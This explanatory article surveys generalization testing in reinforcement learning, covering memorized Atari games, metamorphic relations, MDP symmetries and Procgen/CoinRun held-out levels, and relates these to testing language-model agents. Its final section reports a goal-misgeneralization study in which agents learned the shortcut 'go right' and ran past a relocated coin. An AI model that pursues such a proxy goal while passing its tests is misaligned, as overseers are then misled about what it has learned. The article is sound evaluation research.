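# New levels, altered observations and relabeled actions: what reinforcement-learning generalization tests teach about testing language-model agents

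## Reinforcement learning, fixed benchmarks and tests without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Much of the research has used video games, which keep score automatically and are easy to restart. From about 2018, researchers began to change the games after training by drawing new levels, recoloring the screen, or shuffling what the buttons did. Agents with excellent training scores often did badly on the changed games, and many had memorized what they had trained on. Engineers who test language models that operate software now make similar changes and check whether the outcome changes or stays the same, as it should. Their method comes from software testing, where it developed separately from the research on games.

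### A small game and its vocabulary

In a simple example, a robot stands in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five board. A coin lies three squares to the right and two up, and there is a pit somewhere off the direct route. The program that steers the robot is the *agent*, and everything else, including the rules, is the *environment*. The environment's *state* at each step is the positions of the robot, coin and pit. The agent's input is its *observation*, which may leave out part of the state. If it covers only the squares next to the robot, for example, the coin can be out of sight. The agent responds with an *action* (up, down, left or right), the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, say 1 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one playthrough, which ends when the robot reaches the coin, falls into the pit or uses up 50 moves.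 A *level* is one layout of the board.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed, and learning means improving that rule. The usual formal model, a Markov decision process, has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such step. A good policy has a high expected *return*, the total reward over an episode. Training algorithms commonly discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return from step t onwards is r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a coin with a reward of 1 that the robot reaches on its fifth move adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to the return from the start, and reaching it sooner would add more.

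A policy can earn the full reward on this level without using any information from the board, by always playing right, right, right, up, up.

### Training and scoring on the same Atari games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) provided the standard collection of games in the 2010s, with a common interface to games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used it to train a neural network that became known as DQN, short for deep Q-network. DQN received the last four screen images, shrunk and turned gray, and chose among 4 to 18 joystick actions, depending on the game. Its reward was the change in score. It could not see the internal state of the emulator, the program that imitates the console. With the same design and settings for all seven games, DQN outperformed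 all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) described the goal as a single algorithm with fixed settings that learns each game separately. Researchers used the same design for every game but trained a separate network on each one, then tested that network on the same game.

This made some sense at the time, though it looks odd to anyone used to other kinds of machine learning, where a test set kept apart from the training data is routine. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that games researchers had widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, so it was news that one could learn a game from pixels at all. The theory did not call for a separate test either, because an agent whose task is a single game only has to do well at that game. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study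 on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the formal problem is usually one of continual learning, in which the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can and there is no point at which training ends.

Researchers guarded against one kind of overfitting, which is tuning an algorithm's settings to the games used to evaluate it. Bellemare and colleagues chose their settings on a few games and then ran the algorithm on the others. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that later work followed this practice inconsistently, and that some groups tuned their settings game by game. The 2015 Double Q-learning paper argued that the games differ too much for tuning alone to overfit them. That seems right about settings, but the argument doesn't address what a network with some 1.5 million adjustable weights has stored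 about the one game on which it trained for 200 million frames.

*ToyBox* (2018), which presents reimplemented Atari games for testing agents, describes the resulting practice, in which a researcher trains a model on a game and then demonstrates its learning by running it in that same game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues still called this customary. They noted that standard techniques against overfitting were rare in deep reinforcement learning, presumably because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

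### Brute, a player that replays a script

Atari games make memorization unusually easy. The original console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment at first added none. Each game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. Some of the environment's developers wrote an algorithm called Brute to exploit this.

As Machado and colleagues explain, Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with what followed. Because the game is deterministic, Brute can learn a branch's reward from one visit instead of averaging over many. It works backwards from the tips of the tree to find the highest total reward available from each point, replays the best sequence found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. The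 stored histories include the screen images, but these don't help it choose the next move, because in a deterministic game the actions already determine every image. On the five-by-five board, Brute would wander for a while and then settle on right, right, right, up, up.

In results its developers reported in 2015, Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. It did less well in the 2017 comparison, which used a different protocol. Methods played five games for 50 million frames, and their score was the average of the last 100 episodes. Brute roughly doubled DQN's score on Asterix (6,909 against 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 against 673) but lost on the other three games, most badly on Freeway (1.1 against 32.2). Brute is not a strong player in general, but it plays from a script and had still matched or beaten methods meant to respond to the screen. The scores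 alone don't show which kind of method produced them.

When the emulator repeated the previous button press at random a quarter of the time, Brute's score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. DQN was evidently doing more than repeating one sequence of actions, so Brute's success does not prove that the learning methods had memorized their games in the same way. Nobody could have settled the matter from the benchmark scores alone. Researchers responded by adding random starting positions and randomly repeated actions, and eventually by testing on levels held out of training.

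### Testing without an answer key

A game score is a limited answer key. It shows whether the robot reached the coin, but not whether the policy would find a coin placed elsewhere. Software engineers had long faced a more basic problem, because for some programs they could not check whether the output was correct.

A *test oracle* is the mechanism a tester uses to decide whether a program's output is correct. Chen and Tse (2021) define the *oracle problem* as the situation where no oracle exists or applying it takes too long. Their example is a program that computes the sine of an angle to 99 decimal places. No ordinary table contains the answer, and a second program used to check it would itself need checking.

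The tester does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for any angle x in radians. Suppose the program returns 0.9093 for x = 2 and 0.9117 for π − 2, which is about 1.1416. At least one of the outputs is wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the sine of either number.

This is *metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced in *Metamorphic Testing* as a way to make new test cases from old ones. They objected that testers studied the cases that exposed an error but set aside those the program passed, even though a closely related case might reveal an error that a passed one had missed. In one of their examples, a mistake in one line of a search program makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half of a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 at position 6 but fails to find its neighbors, 18 and 40.

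Another of their examples has no practical answer key. A program must find the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that a proposed route exists is easy, but confirming that no shorter one exists may be about as hard as solving the problem again. So the tester swaps the start and destination and runs the program again. The distance should be the same, though the route may differ if several are equally short. The tester can also pick a point along the reported route and ask for the shortest distance to it and from it. The two distances must add up to the original total. Chen and colleagues note that the swap works only if every link can be traveled in both directions. In a city with one-way streets, a correct program could fail the test.

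A *metamorphic relation* states how a system's result should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes its input in a known way. In their survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), including T. Y. Chen from the 1998 paper, write it as a relation R over two or more inputs and their outputs, R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where f is the function that the system should compute. The tester derives *follow-up* inputs from *source* inputs, runs the system on all of them and checks whether R holds. For the sine function, x₂ = π − x₁ and R requires f(x₁) = f(x₂). R can also be more complex than equality between two outputs, as in the route example, where it involves the sum of two distances.

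A correct program must satisfy the relation, but satisfying it may be far from enough to show that a program is correct. For example, a broken sine program that returns 0 for every angle still satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x).

The same procedure works on a game. A tester can mirror the five-by-five board from left to right and leave the buttons unchanged. Every route to the coin then has a mirror image of equal length, so a player who finds the coin in five moves on one board should need five on the other. The tester does not have to know whether five is the minimum. On the mirrored board, the script "right, right, right, up, up" runs into the wall and never reaches the coin.

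### From game agents to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. It becomes a *language-model agent* when it acts in steps, through tool calls, commands or clicks, and reads the results of each step before taking the next. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of tests for such agents, describes a task in terms close to those of the board game: an initial state, a set of tools, a written task description and a verifier that inspects the final state. In the travel-booking tasks, the state is a small database of flights and reservations. The agent acts by calling tools such as `search_flights` and `confirm_booking`, and observes the text they return. At the end of the episode, the verifier checks that the reservation exists, has the status "confirmed" and carries the right passenger's name.

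Gupta also applies metamorphic relations to this setting. Two wordings of the same request should lead to equivalent final states, whatever tool calls the agent makes. With a mixture of paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, the success rate of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, since superseded, fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. Based on the published design, that is a difference of 14 episodes out of 160, covering only 20 distinct tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the method of comparison should stay useful longer than the result.

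The vocabulary of policies and episodes therefore fits both kinds of agent, but the agents differ in what they have learned from. DQN started from random weights and learned only from the game it was playing, so an experimenter could, in principle, list every frame it had seen. A language model is pretrained on a vast corpus, and the developers of the leading models disclose little about its contents. The corpus may or may not include the software environment used to test the agent, or something very like it.

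Names also matter to a language model. DQN had one output unit for each joystick action, but its input included no labels such as "fire" or "left", so it had to learn by trial what each unit did. A language-model agent reads that a tool is called `cancel_meeting`, usually along with a description of the tool and a request in ordinary sentences, so it can choose a sensible first action without trial and error.

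Finally, a language-model agent can adapt within an episode while its weights stay fixed, because examples or error messages in its context change what it does next. When a model picks up a task this way, researchers call it in-context learning. In Gupta's experiments with deliberately failing tools, agents that alternate written reasoning with actions showed a modest form of adaptation, recovering from 38 of 47 faults, typically with about one extra call. Game agents can have some of this ability too. Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a memory so that they could explore mazes of which they saw only a small patch at a time. But DQN had only its four most recent frames, so it could retain almost nothing it had found out since the episode began.

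## When a changed environment still poses the same task

A tester who mirrors the five-by-five board expects a competent player to need as many moves as before. This assumes the two boards are equally hard, which seems obvious for a mirror image but less so for other changes. When equal difficulty can be proved, the tester can compare scores directly. Other changes still make useful tests, but they support weaker conclusions.

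### A corridor and its mirror image

Let M be a Markov decision process, with p(s′ | s, a) and γ as before. Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that policy π picks a in s. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and the *optimal value* V*(s) is the highest value of s under any policy.

An agent starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor and moves left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering cell 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From cell 2 the best move earns the reward at once, so V*(2) = 1. From cell 1 the reward comes one move later, so V*(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

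In a reversed corridor, the agent starts in cell 3 and earns its reward on entering cell 1. Two maps translate the original corridor into this one. The state map f swaps cells 1 and 3 and leaves cell 2 unchanged, and the action map g swaps left and right. The step "right from cell 1 to cell 2" becomes "left from cell 3 to cell 2", with the same probability and reward, and the same holds for every other step. The optimal value from the start is again 0.9.

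Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, gave the general definition, for a class of processes in which actions may also take varying amounts of time. They allow a separate action map g_s for each state s. If every action takes one step, M and M′ are *isomorphic* when f matches their states one to one, each g_s matches the actions one to one, and for all s, s′ and a

p′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = p(s′ | s, a)

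R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

The separate action maps matter when, for example, a wiring fault swaps the two buttons only in cell 2. The faulty corridor is still isomorphic to the original, because g₂ can swap the actions while g₁ leaves them unchanged.

It takes only a few lines to show that optimal value survives. Optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)],

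where the sum runs over all next states s′. Write the same equation for M′ at the state f(s). Every action available there is g_s(a) for exactly one a, and every next state is f(s′) for exactly one s′, so the two conditions above let us replace p′ and R′ with p and R:

V′*(f(s)) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V′*(f(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for M, with V′*(f(s)) in place of V*(s). For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so V′*(f(s)) = V*(s) in every state. The definition doesn't cover where an episode starts, so a tester has to handle that separately. For example, starting the mirrored corridor in cell 2 would raise the optimal value from 0.9 to 1.

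Something stronger holds for policies that are not optimal. Any policy π for M has a counterpart π′ for M′, given by the condition

π′(g_s(a) | f(s)) = π(a | s).

The counterpart policy π′ makes the matching choice in each matching state. Every sequence of steps under π therefore corresponds to one under π′ with the same probability and rewards, so the two policies' returns have the same average and spread. For example, suppose a policy moves right 80 percent of the time and left 20 percent in every cell. With no limit on moves, its value from the start of the original corridor is 0.83. Its counterpart moves left 80 percent of the time and has the same value in the mirrored corridor. If the original policy is used unchanged in the mirrored corridor, its value is 0.24.

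### Extra detail and near-symmetry

A changed environment often contains details that the original lacks. If a lamp in the corridor flickers at random, there are six states instead of three (each cell with the lamp on or off), so no one-to-one map exists. But the lamp affects neither the moves nor the reward. Ravindran and Barto cover such cases with a *homomorphism*, a map from the detailed process to the simpler one that may send several states or actions to the same image. The condition on rewards is unchanged. For transitions, the probability of reaching a state in the simple process must equal the total probability of reaching the detailed states that f maps to it.

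A grid that is symmetric about a diagonal can be reduced to a smaller one by merging each cell with its mirror image, because moving east from one brings the agent as close to the goal as moving north from the other. Merged state-action pairs provably have the same optimal value, and an optimal policy for the smaller grid yields one for the full grid. To act in the full grid, the agent looks up its merged state and takes an action that corresponds to the best one there.

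A *task-preserving transformation* is a change to an environment under which every solution of the original maps to an equally good solution of the changed version. Mirroring the corridor and adding the lamp are both examples.

Near-symmetry is much less useful. In *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004), Ravindran and Barto consider a grid where the move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and the move north with probability 0.8. Merging them no longer guarantees equal optimal values. The paper does bound how much an agent can lose by planning with the merged model:

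2/(1 − γ) × (K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2).

Here K_r is the largest error in an expected reward, K_p is the largest total error in the transition probabilities for one action, and δ is the range of rewards in the merged model. Suppose the model uses the average success probability, 0.85, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Then K_r = 0.05, K_p = 0.1 and δ = 0.85, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 8.65. This bound is useless because no return in this grid can exceed 1. The actual loss may be zero. When a symmetry is only approximate, a tester would do better to measure the difficulty of both versions, for instance with a planner that can solve each exactly.

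### Same action or matching action

A function is *invariant* under a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, and *equivariant* if its output changes in a corresponding way. If L transforms the input and K the output, F is equivariant when F(L[x]) = K[F(x)], and invariance is the special case in which K does nothing. In the mirrored corridor, a good agent's actions are equivariant and its return is invariant. When only the lamp changes, its actions should be invariant too. A tester who confuses the two and requires the same actions in the mirrored corridor would fail every competent agent.

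An ordinary neural network has neither property by default. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. Reversing all four signs gives the mirror image of the state, so the correct push reverses too. But a network that has learned to catch a pole falling to the left may still have to learn separately to catch one falling to the right.

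Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, built the symmetry into the weights. In a single-layer network that computes one score for "left" and one for "right" from the four numbers, mirrored inputs swap the scores only if the four weights for "right" are the negatives of those for "left" and the two constant terms are equal. This constraint reduces the adjustable numbers from ten to five. For bigger networks, their program finds the permitted weights numerically by averaging random weight matrices over all the transformations. The averaged matrices satisfy the constraint, and training adjusts only how they are combined.

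These networks learned faster than standard ones on CartPole, on a grid where the agent chases moving prey, and on Pong. On Pong they also beat two methods that gave an ordinary network mirrored copies of its inputs. On Breakout the advantage was much smaller. These experiments measured speed of learning, not performance on changed games. A fully equivariant network would pass a mirror test even with random weights, much as the broken sine program satisfied its relation by always returning 0.

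### What a tester may compare

A transformation that preserves the task lets the tester compare each run with its counterpart. Both versions have the same optimal return, so a lasting difference in score comes from the agent, not from the task's difficulty.

An agent can score lower on a new level just because the level is harder. If the corridor gets one more cell, the best possible return falls from 0.9 to 0.81, so an agent that plays perfectly both times still scores 0.09 lower. Testers usually don't know how much levels differ in difficulty, so they have to draw many levels from the same generator and compare the agent's average score on training levels with its average on held-out ones.

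An easier version of a task allows a one-sided check. Suppose that entering cell 2 now earns the reward and ends the episode. The best return rises to 1, and an agent that used to get 0.9 should still get at least 0.9. A lower score indicates a fault, but an improvement is expected and it is hard to say how large it should be.

If two versions of a task have the same optimal value but an agent's expected returns differ between them, the agent must fall short of the optimum in at least one. Comparing paired runs can therefore reveal a shortfall without the tester having to compute the optimum. Equal optimal values describe the best policy, so an imperfect agent can score 0.83 in one corridor and 0.24 in its mirror image without violating any theorem. Whether the shortfall counts as a defect depends on what the agent is for, and someone who will only run it in the original corridor may not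 care. Swapping action labels without notice complicates the comparison, because the agent has to discover the action map before it can use it.

An agent can do equally well in both versions without making matching moves. On the five-by-five board, several routes to the coin are equally short, so a perfect player may go right first on one board and up first on its mirror image. It is therefore safer to compare returns than individual actions.

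An agent can also succeed in one version and fail in the other by chance. If it succeeds in 80 percent of its runs in each version, independently, this will happen in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of pairs. A single mismatch therefore proves little unless both the agent and the environment are deterministic. Over many pairs, an agent that handles both versions equally well should fail alone in each about equally often, so a clear imbalance is evidence that the agent handles one version worse.

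### Fewer cars on the road

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022), an early application of metamorphic testing to learned policies, is based on one-sided checks. A crash in a driving game may not be the policy's fault, since traffic can make it unavoidable. Eniser and colleagues therefore say that a policy has a bug in state s if it fails there more often than the best possible policy would. Checking this directly would require knowing the best policy, which is usually infeasible.

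Their way around this is to compare a state with an easier one. State t *relaxes* state s if, for any policy that starts in s, some policy that starts in t succeeds whenever the first one does, under the same random events. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves. Relaxation implies P*(t) ≤ P*(s). If the policy under test fails more often from the easier state, then

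P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t),

and the policy has a bug in t. The tester needs only the two failure rates of the policy itself.

In the Highway game, a car drives along a two-lane road, and removing a car ahead relaxes the state. Any decisions that worked before will still work, because the other cars keep their lane and speed regardless of the traffic around them. This would be less certain with human drivers, who react to gaps. A program collected varied traffic situations by taking random or policy-guided steps. For each situation, it tried up to 500 harder versions with an extra car and reported a bug if the policy failed less often in a harder version than in the original. It estimated each failure rate from 50 runs.

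This game is small enough to solve exactly, so Eniser and colleagues could count the bugs their method missed. Averaged over eight 24-hour runs, the method found 553.2 of 588.7 bugs. A quicker variant fixes the random events and runs each situation once. It found 71.2 of the 79.8 failures that were avoidable under those fixed events, while checking whether the policy chose the same action in the harder and easier states found 40.3. The quick variant can report a sensible decision as a failure because it turned out badly under one particular sequence of traffic. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, 98 percent of the failures that the variant reported were also bugs in the full sense.

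In LunarLander, a search for alternative actions found that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting crashes is not enough. But the one-sided check passes even a policy that crashes in every state, because that policy never does worse on an easier one. The changes must also be small, because a drastic simplification seldom reveals a failure. For example, a policy that copes with heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road.

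Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) derived relaxations automatically for classical planning problems, where a formal model of the actions is available. Their approach found bugs much faster than methods that search for a better plan.

### Rotated rules in Pac-Man

Parts of a player's task in a maze may be symmetric even when the whole maze is not. For example, avoiding a wall to the north is the same problem as avoiding a wall to the east. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on these symmetric parts with a method named LEGIBLE.

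LEGIBLE extracts if-then rules from a trained policy's behavior, such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". It then rotates each rule to the other three directions and plays the game again, forcing the policy to follow all four versions. If the average reward rises significantly, the policy had probably learned the rule in one direction and not in another. In the driving games, the method swaps left and right lanes and applies a rule about one nearby car to the others. A rule counts as helpful only if it raises the reward, so a mistaken symmetry will usually lower the score instead of producing a false alarm.

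In six Pac-Man levels, 8 to 16 percent of the symmetric rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with 0 to 4 percent of randomly composed ones. This is decent evidence that the policies had missed some rotations. The results from the five driving games are less convincing. In three of them, random rules exposed more weaknesses than symmetric ones, so a higher reward does not always indicate a missing symmetry. In the basic highway game, 5 percent of the symmetric rule sets exposed a weakness, no more than a 5 percent significance threshold could produce by chance.

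Enforcing a selection of the discovered rules also improved the policy, raising its average reward in the full-size Pac-Man level with capsules from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6. Training the original policy for twice as long gave an average of 1,552.4, so more training apparently would not have taught it the missing rotations.

### Nine relations with trained thresholds

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, wanted relations that would apply to many environments without a designer having to find a symmetry in each. They proposed nine:

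- Three concern the first action. After a slight change to the starting state (random noise, a shift or a rescaling), the agent should act almost as before.
- Three make the same slight changes and require the last part of the two runs to be similar.
- One requires a longer run to collect more reward than a shorter run from the same start, by some margin.
- Two repeat a run from an identical start and require similar sequences of states or of rewards.

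None of these relations is an isomorphism. Repeating a run checks only consistency, and the relations about slight changes are based on an expectation that good behavior is smooth. Li and colleagues justify them with assumptions, including that small changes in a state have bounded effects on the next state and the reward, and that the agent is deterministic and has no memory. Even so, one of the relations cannot hold everywhere. When an agent has only a few discrete actions, as in CartPole, this relation requires its first action to be *identical* after a slight change. But any agent that sometimes pushes left and sometimes right has to switch somewhere, and states on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close.

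MDPMORPH sets numerical thresholds for "almost" and "similar" using a trained agent assumed to be correct. Each threshold starts at zero. The program runs 4,000 test cases, raising the threshold whenever the agent violates the relation and lowering it slightly otherwise, until the agent passes. It also uses deliberately damaged copies of the agent, with altered weights, neurons or layers, to keep the thresholds tight enough to catch faults.

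Li and colleagues then tried the relations on 80 other damaged copies in each of three environments. On average, a relation caught 73 percent of the copies in CartPole, 93 percent in LunarLander and 87 percent in BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. Every copy was caught by at least one relation. The most effective relation, which compares reward sequences from identical starts, caught 96 or 97 percent in each environment.

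Those figures look less impressive given how poorly the damaged agents performed. The undamaged agents completed 95, 96 and 90 percent of their tasks, while the median damaged copy completed none in CartPole or BipedalWalker and 53 percent in LunarLander. Counting completed tasks would have exposed most of the damaged agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle faults. The undamaged agents also failed some tasks, and training the thresholds until these agents pass builds any weakness they have into the standard. Li and colleagues therefore restrict trained thresholds to regression testing, which checks whether a later version of the same agent has got worse.

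A learned threshold also changes what a violation means. A sine program that breaks its relation by more than rounding error is wrong, whereas an agent that exceeds a learned threshold has behaved less consistently than a reference agent did in a sample of runs. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software, gives the example of a damaged CartPole agent that balanced the pole in one run and soon dropped it in another from the same start. The authors consider this a clear flaw, but a sound agent could in principle fail the same check through an unlucky disturbance, because they had added random noise to CartPole and the software runs each pair only once by default.

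The undamaged agents passed all 1,000 held-out test cases for each relation. If those cases are independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A tester who ran 10,000 pairs on a new version might then see as many as 30 violations even if the agent had not got worse.

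## New levels from the same generator

A single new level may be harder than the training levels, but if one program makes all the levels, a few thousand of them will be about as hard, on average, as another few thousand. An agent that has learned the game itself should therefore score about as well on new levels as on its training levels.

### Seeds and held-out levels

Procedural generation means making levels with an algorithm instead of by hand. The algorithm uses pseudorandom numbers to vary the levels, and a single whole number, the *seed*, determines everything in a given level. If seed 17 puts the coin in the top right corner of the five-by-five board and the pit in the center, it will do so every time. A researcher can therefore specify a training set as "seeds 0 to 499", and anyone with the same code can rebuild it.

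The researcher chooses the training seeds and sets others aside for testing. Each training episode uses a randomly chosen training level. After training, the agent plays many episodes on training levels and many on held-out levels with its weights fixed, and the researcher averages the results for each group separately.

The difference between these averages is the *generalization gap*. If J(π, C) is the average return of policy π over a set of levels C, then

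gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues give this formula in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and warn against relying on it alone. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on both sets. An algorithm can also reduce its gap just by doing worse in training. They recommend judging an algorithm mainly by its test score and using the gap as additional information.

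Fixing the weights at test time separates what an agent has already learned from how fast it learns. An earlier benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games let agents practice on the test levels for a million steps, so its scores reflected both. An agent with a memory can still adapt within an episode when its weights are fixed.

### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun for this protocol. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past pits, saws and moving enemies. The episode ends when the player touches an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward. The generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

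They trained nine agents. Eight had fixed training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a fresh random level in every episode. All of them trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed. Each agent played roughly two million episodes, or about 20,000 attempts at each level in the smallest set and 125 at each level in the largest. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and measured each score over 10,000 episodes.

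They also compared two neural networks. The smaller one has three convolutional layers, a design common in Atari research, and the larger one comes from IMPALA, a system for large-scale training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Gap | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels | Gap |
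|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both networks played the training levels almost perfectly but failed a third of the new ones. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels. The small network still overfit considerably at 4,000, while the larger one did nearly as well on new levels as on its training levels. The number of training levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as the game.

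Solving 67 percent of new levels is also less impressive than it sounds, because in a later version of CoinRun, an agent trained without any view of the screen earned half the maximum reward. The versions differ a little, but if a blind agent would also solve half the levels here, the agents trained on 100 levels achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over blind play.

Other games required more training levels. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92 percent of those levels and 68 percent of new ones. The gap was still almost 12 percentage points at 16,000 levels and disappeared only at around 128,000. In CoinRun, with 500 training levels, standard remedies such as penalizing large weights or covering random patches of the screen reduced the gap, and adding randomness to the agent's actions reduced it more.

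### Sixteen games instead of one

The results from CoinRun and the mazes could have been specific to those games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced Procgen, which consists of 16 games with generated levels, including CoinRun. In others, the player crosses busy roads, digs for diamonds or shoots at spaceships. All 16 use the same image size and the same 15 actions, so one training program works for all of them.

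For each game, the researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The test levels came from the full range of seeds, so a training level could turn up in the test, but this hardly ever happens because there are billions of possible seeds.

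To average over games with different scoring systems, they rescaled each return R to

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen and R_max is the best score, or an estimate of it. In CoinRun these are 5 and 10, so an agent with an average return of 8 gets 0.6. The raw score would credit the agent with 80 percent, much of which it could have earned blind.

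In many of the games, the *training* score rose once the training set had passed a certain size. This was unexpected because a bigger training set is harder to fit in most machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, since skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. The effect had already appeared in a variant of CoinRun with several coins, where the average training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with unlimited levels. A poor training score can therefore result from too few training levels, even when it seems that the game is too hard.

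A small gap can also be misleading. In some Procgen games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both sets of levels.

Larger networks helped here too. The researchers compared the IMPALA network with versions two and four times as wide, which have about 4 and 16 times as many weights. The wider networks learned faster on unlimited levels and did better on new levels after training on 500, though the benefit varied by game. The small network from the Atari experiments almost completely failed to learn. These comparisons use three training runs per network, which is enough to show a trend this large but not small differences between games.

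### A fixed sequence of levels

Many commercial games present the same levels in the same order every time. Cobbe and colleagues reproduced this arrangement in Procgen to see what an agent learns from it. Every training episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced each time it completed a level until it failed. There was no limit on the number of levels, but agents rarely got past the twentieth in any game. The researchers used the easier difficulty setting so that agents could make progress.

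In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like steady learning. Scores collapsed in the test, where the researchers changed only the order of the levels, drawing a random sequence for each episode. The paper concludes that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

The scoring exaggerates the collapse somewhat. An episode continues until the first failure, so an agent that completes each level with probability q completes q/(1 − q) levels on average. This average falls from 19 levels to about 2 when q falls from 95 to 67 percent. A moderate drop in the success rate per level can therefore eliminate most of the score, and these results are not directly comparable with the single-level results in the table above.

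Even so, the problem was not visible in the training curves. An agent in this setup spends most of its time on a few early levels, because every failure sends it back to the start. Its score rises as it gets slightly further through the same sequence of levels, just as it would if the agent were getting better at the game in general. The researchers consider the setup roughly like how Atari agents train, although they did not run the experiment on Atari games.

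### Moving the coin

An agent that scores 98 percent on new CoinRun levels has not memorized its training levels, but the score doesn't show that it has learned to get the coin. The generator puts the coin at the far right of every level, including the held-out ones, so an agent that has learned to go right and avoid obstacles would get the same score, however many new levels it was tested on. "Go right" is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on all training levels but isn't the intended rule, and fails when the two rules call for different actions.

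Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two rules. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, far more than are needed to close the gap. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles skillfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

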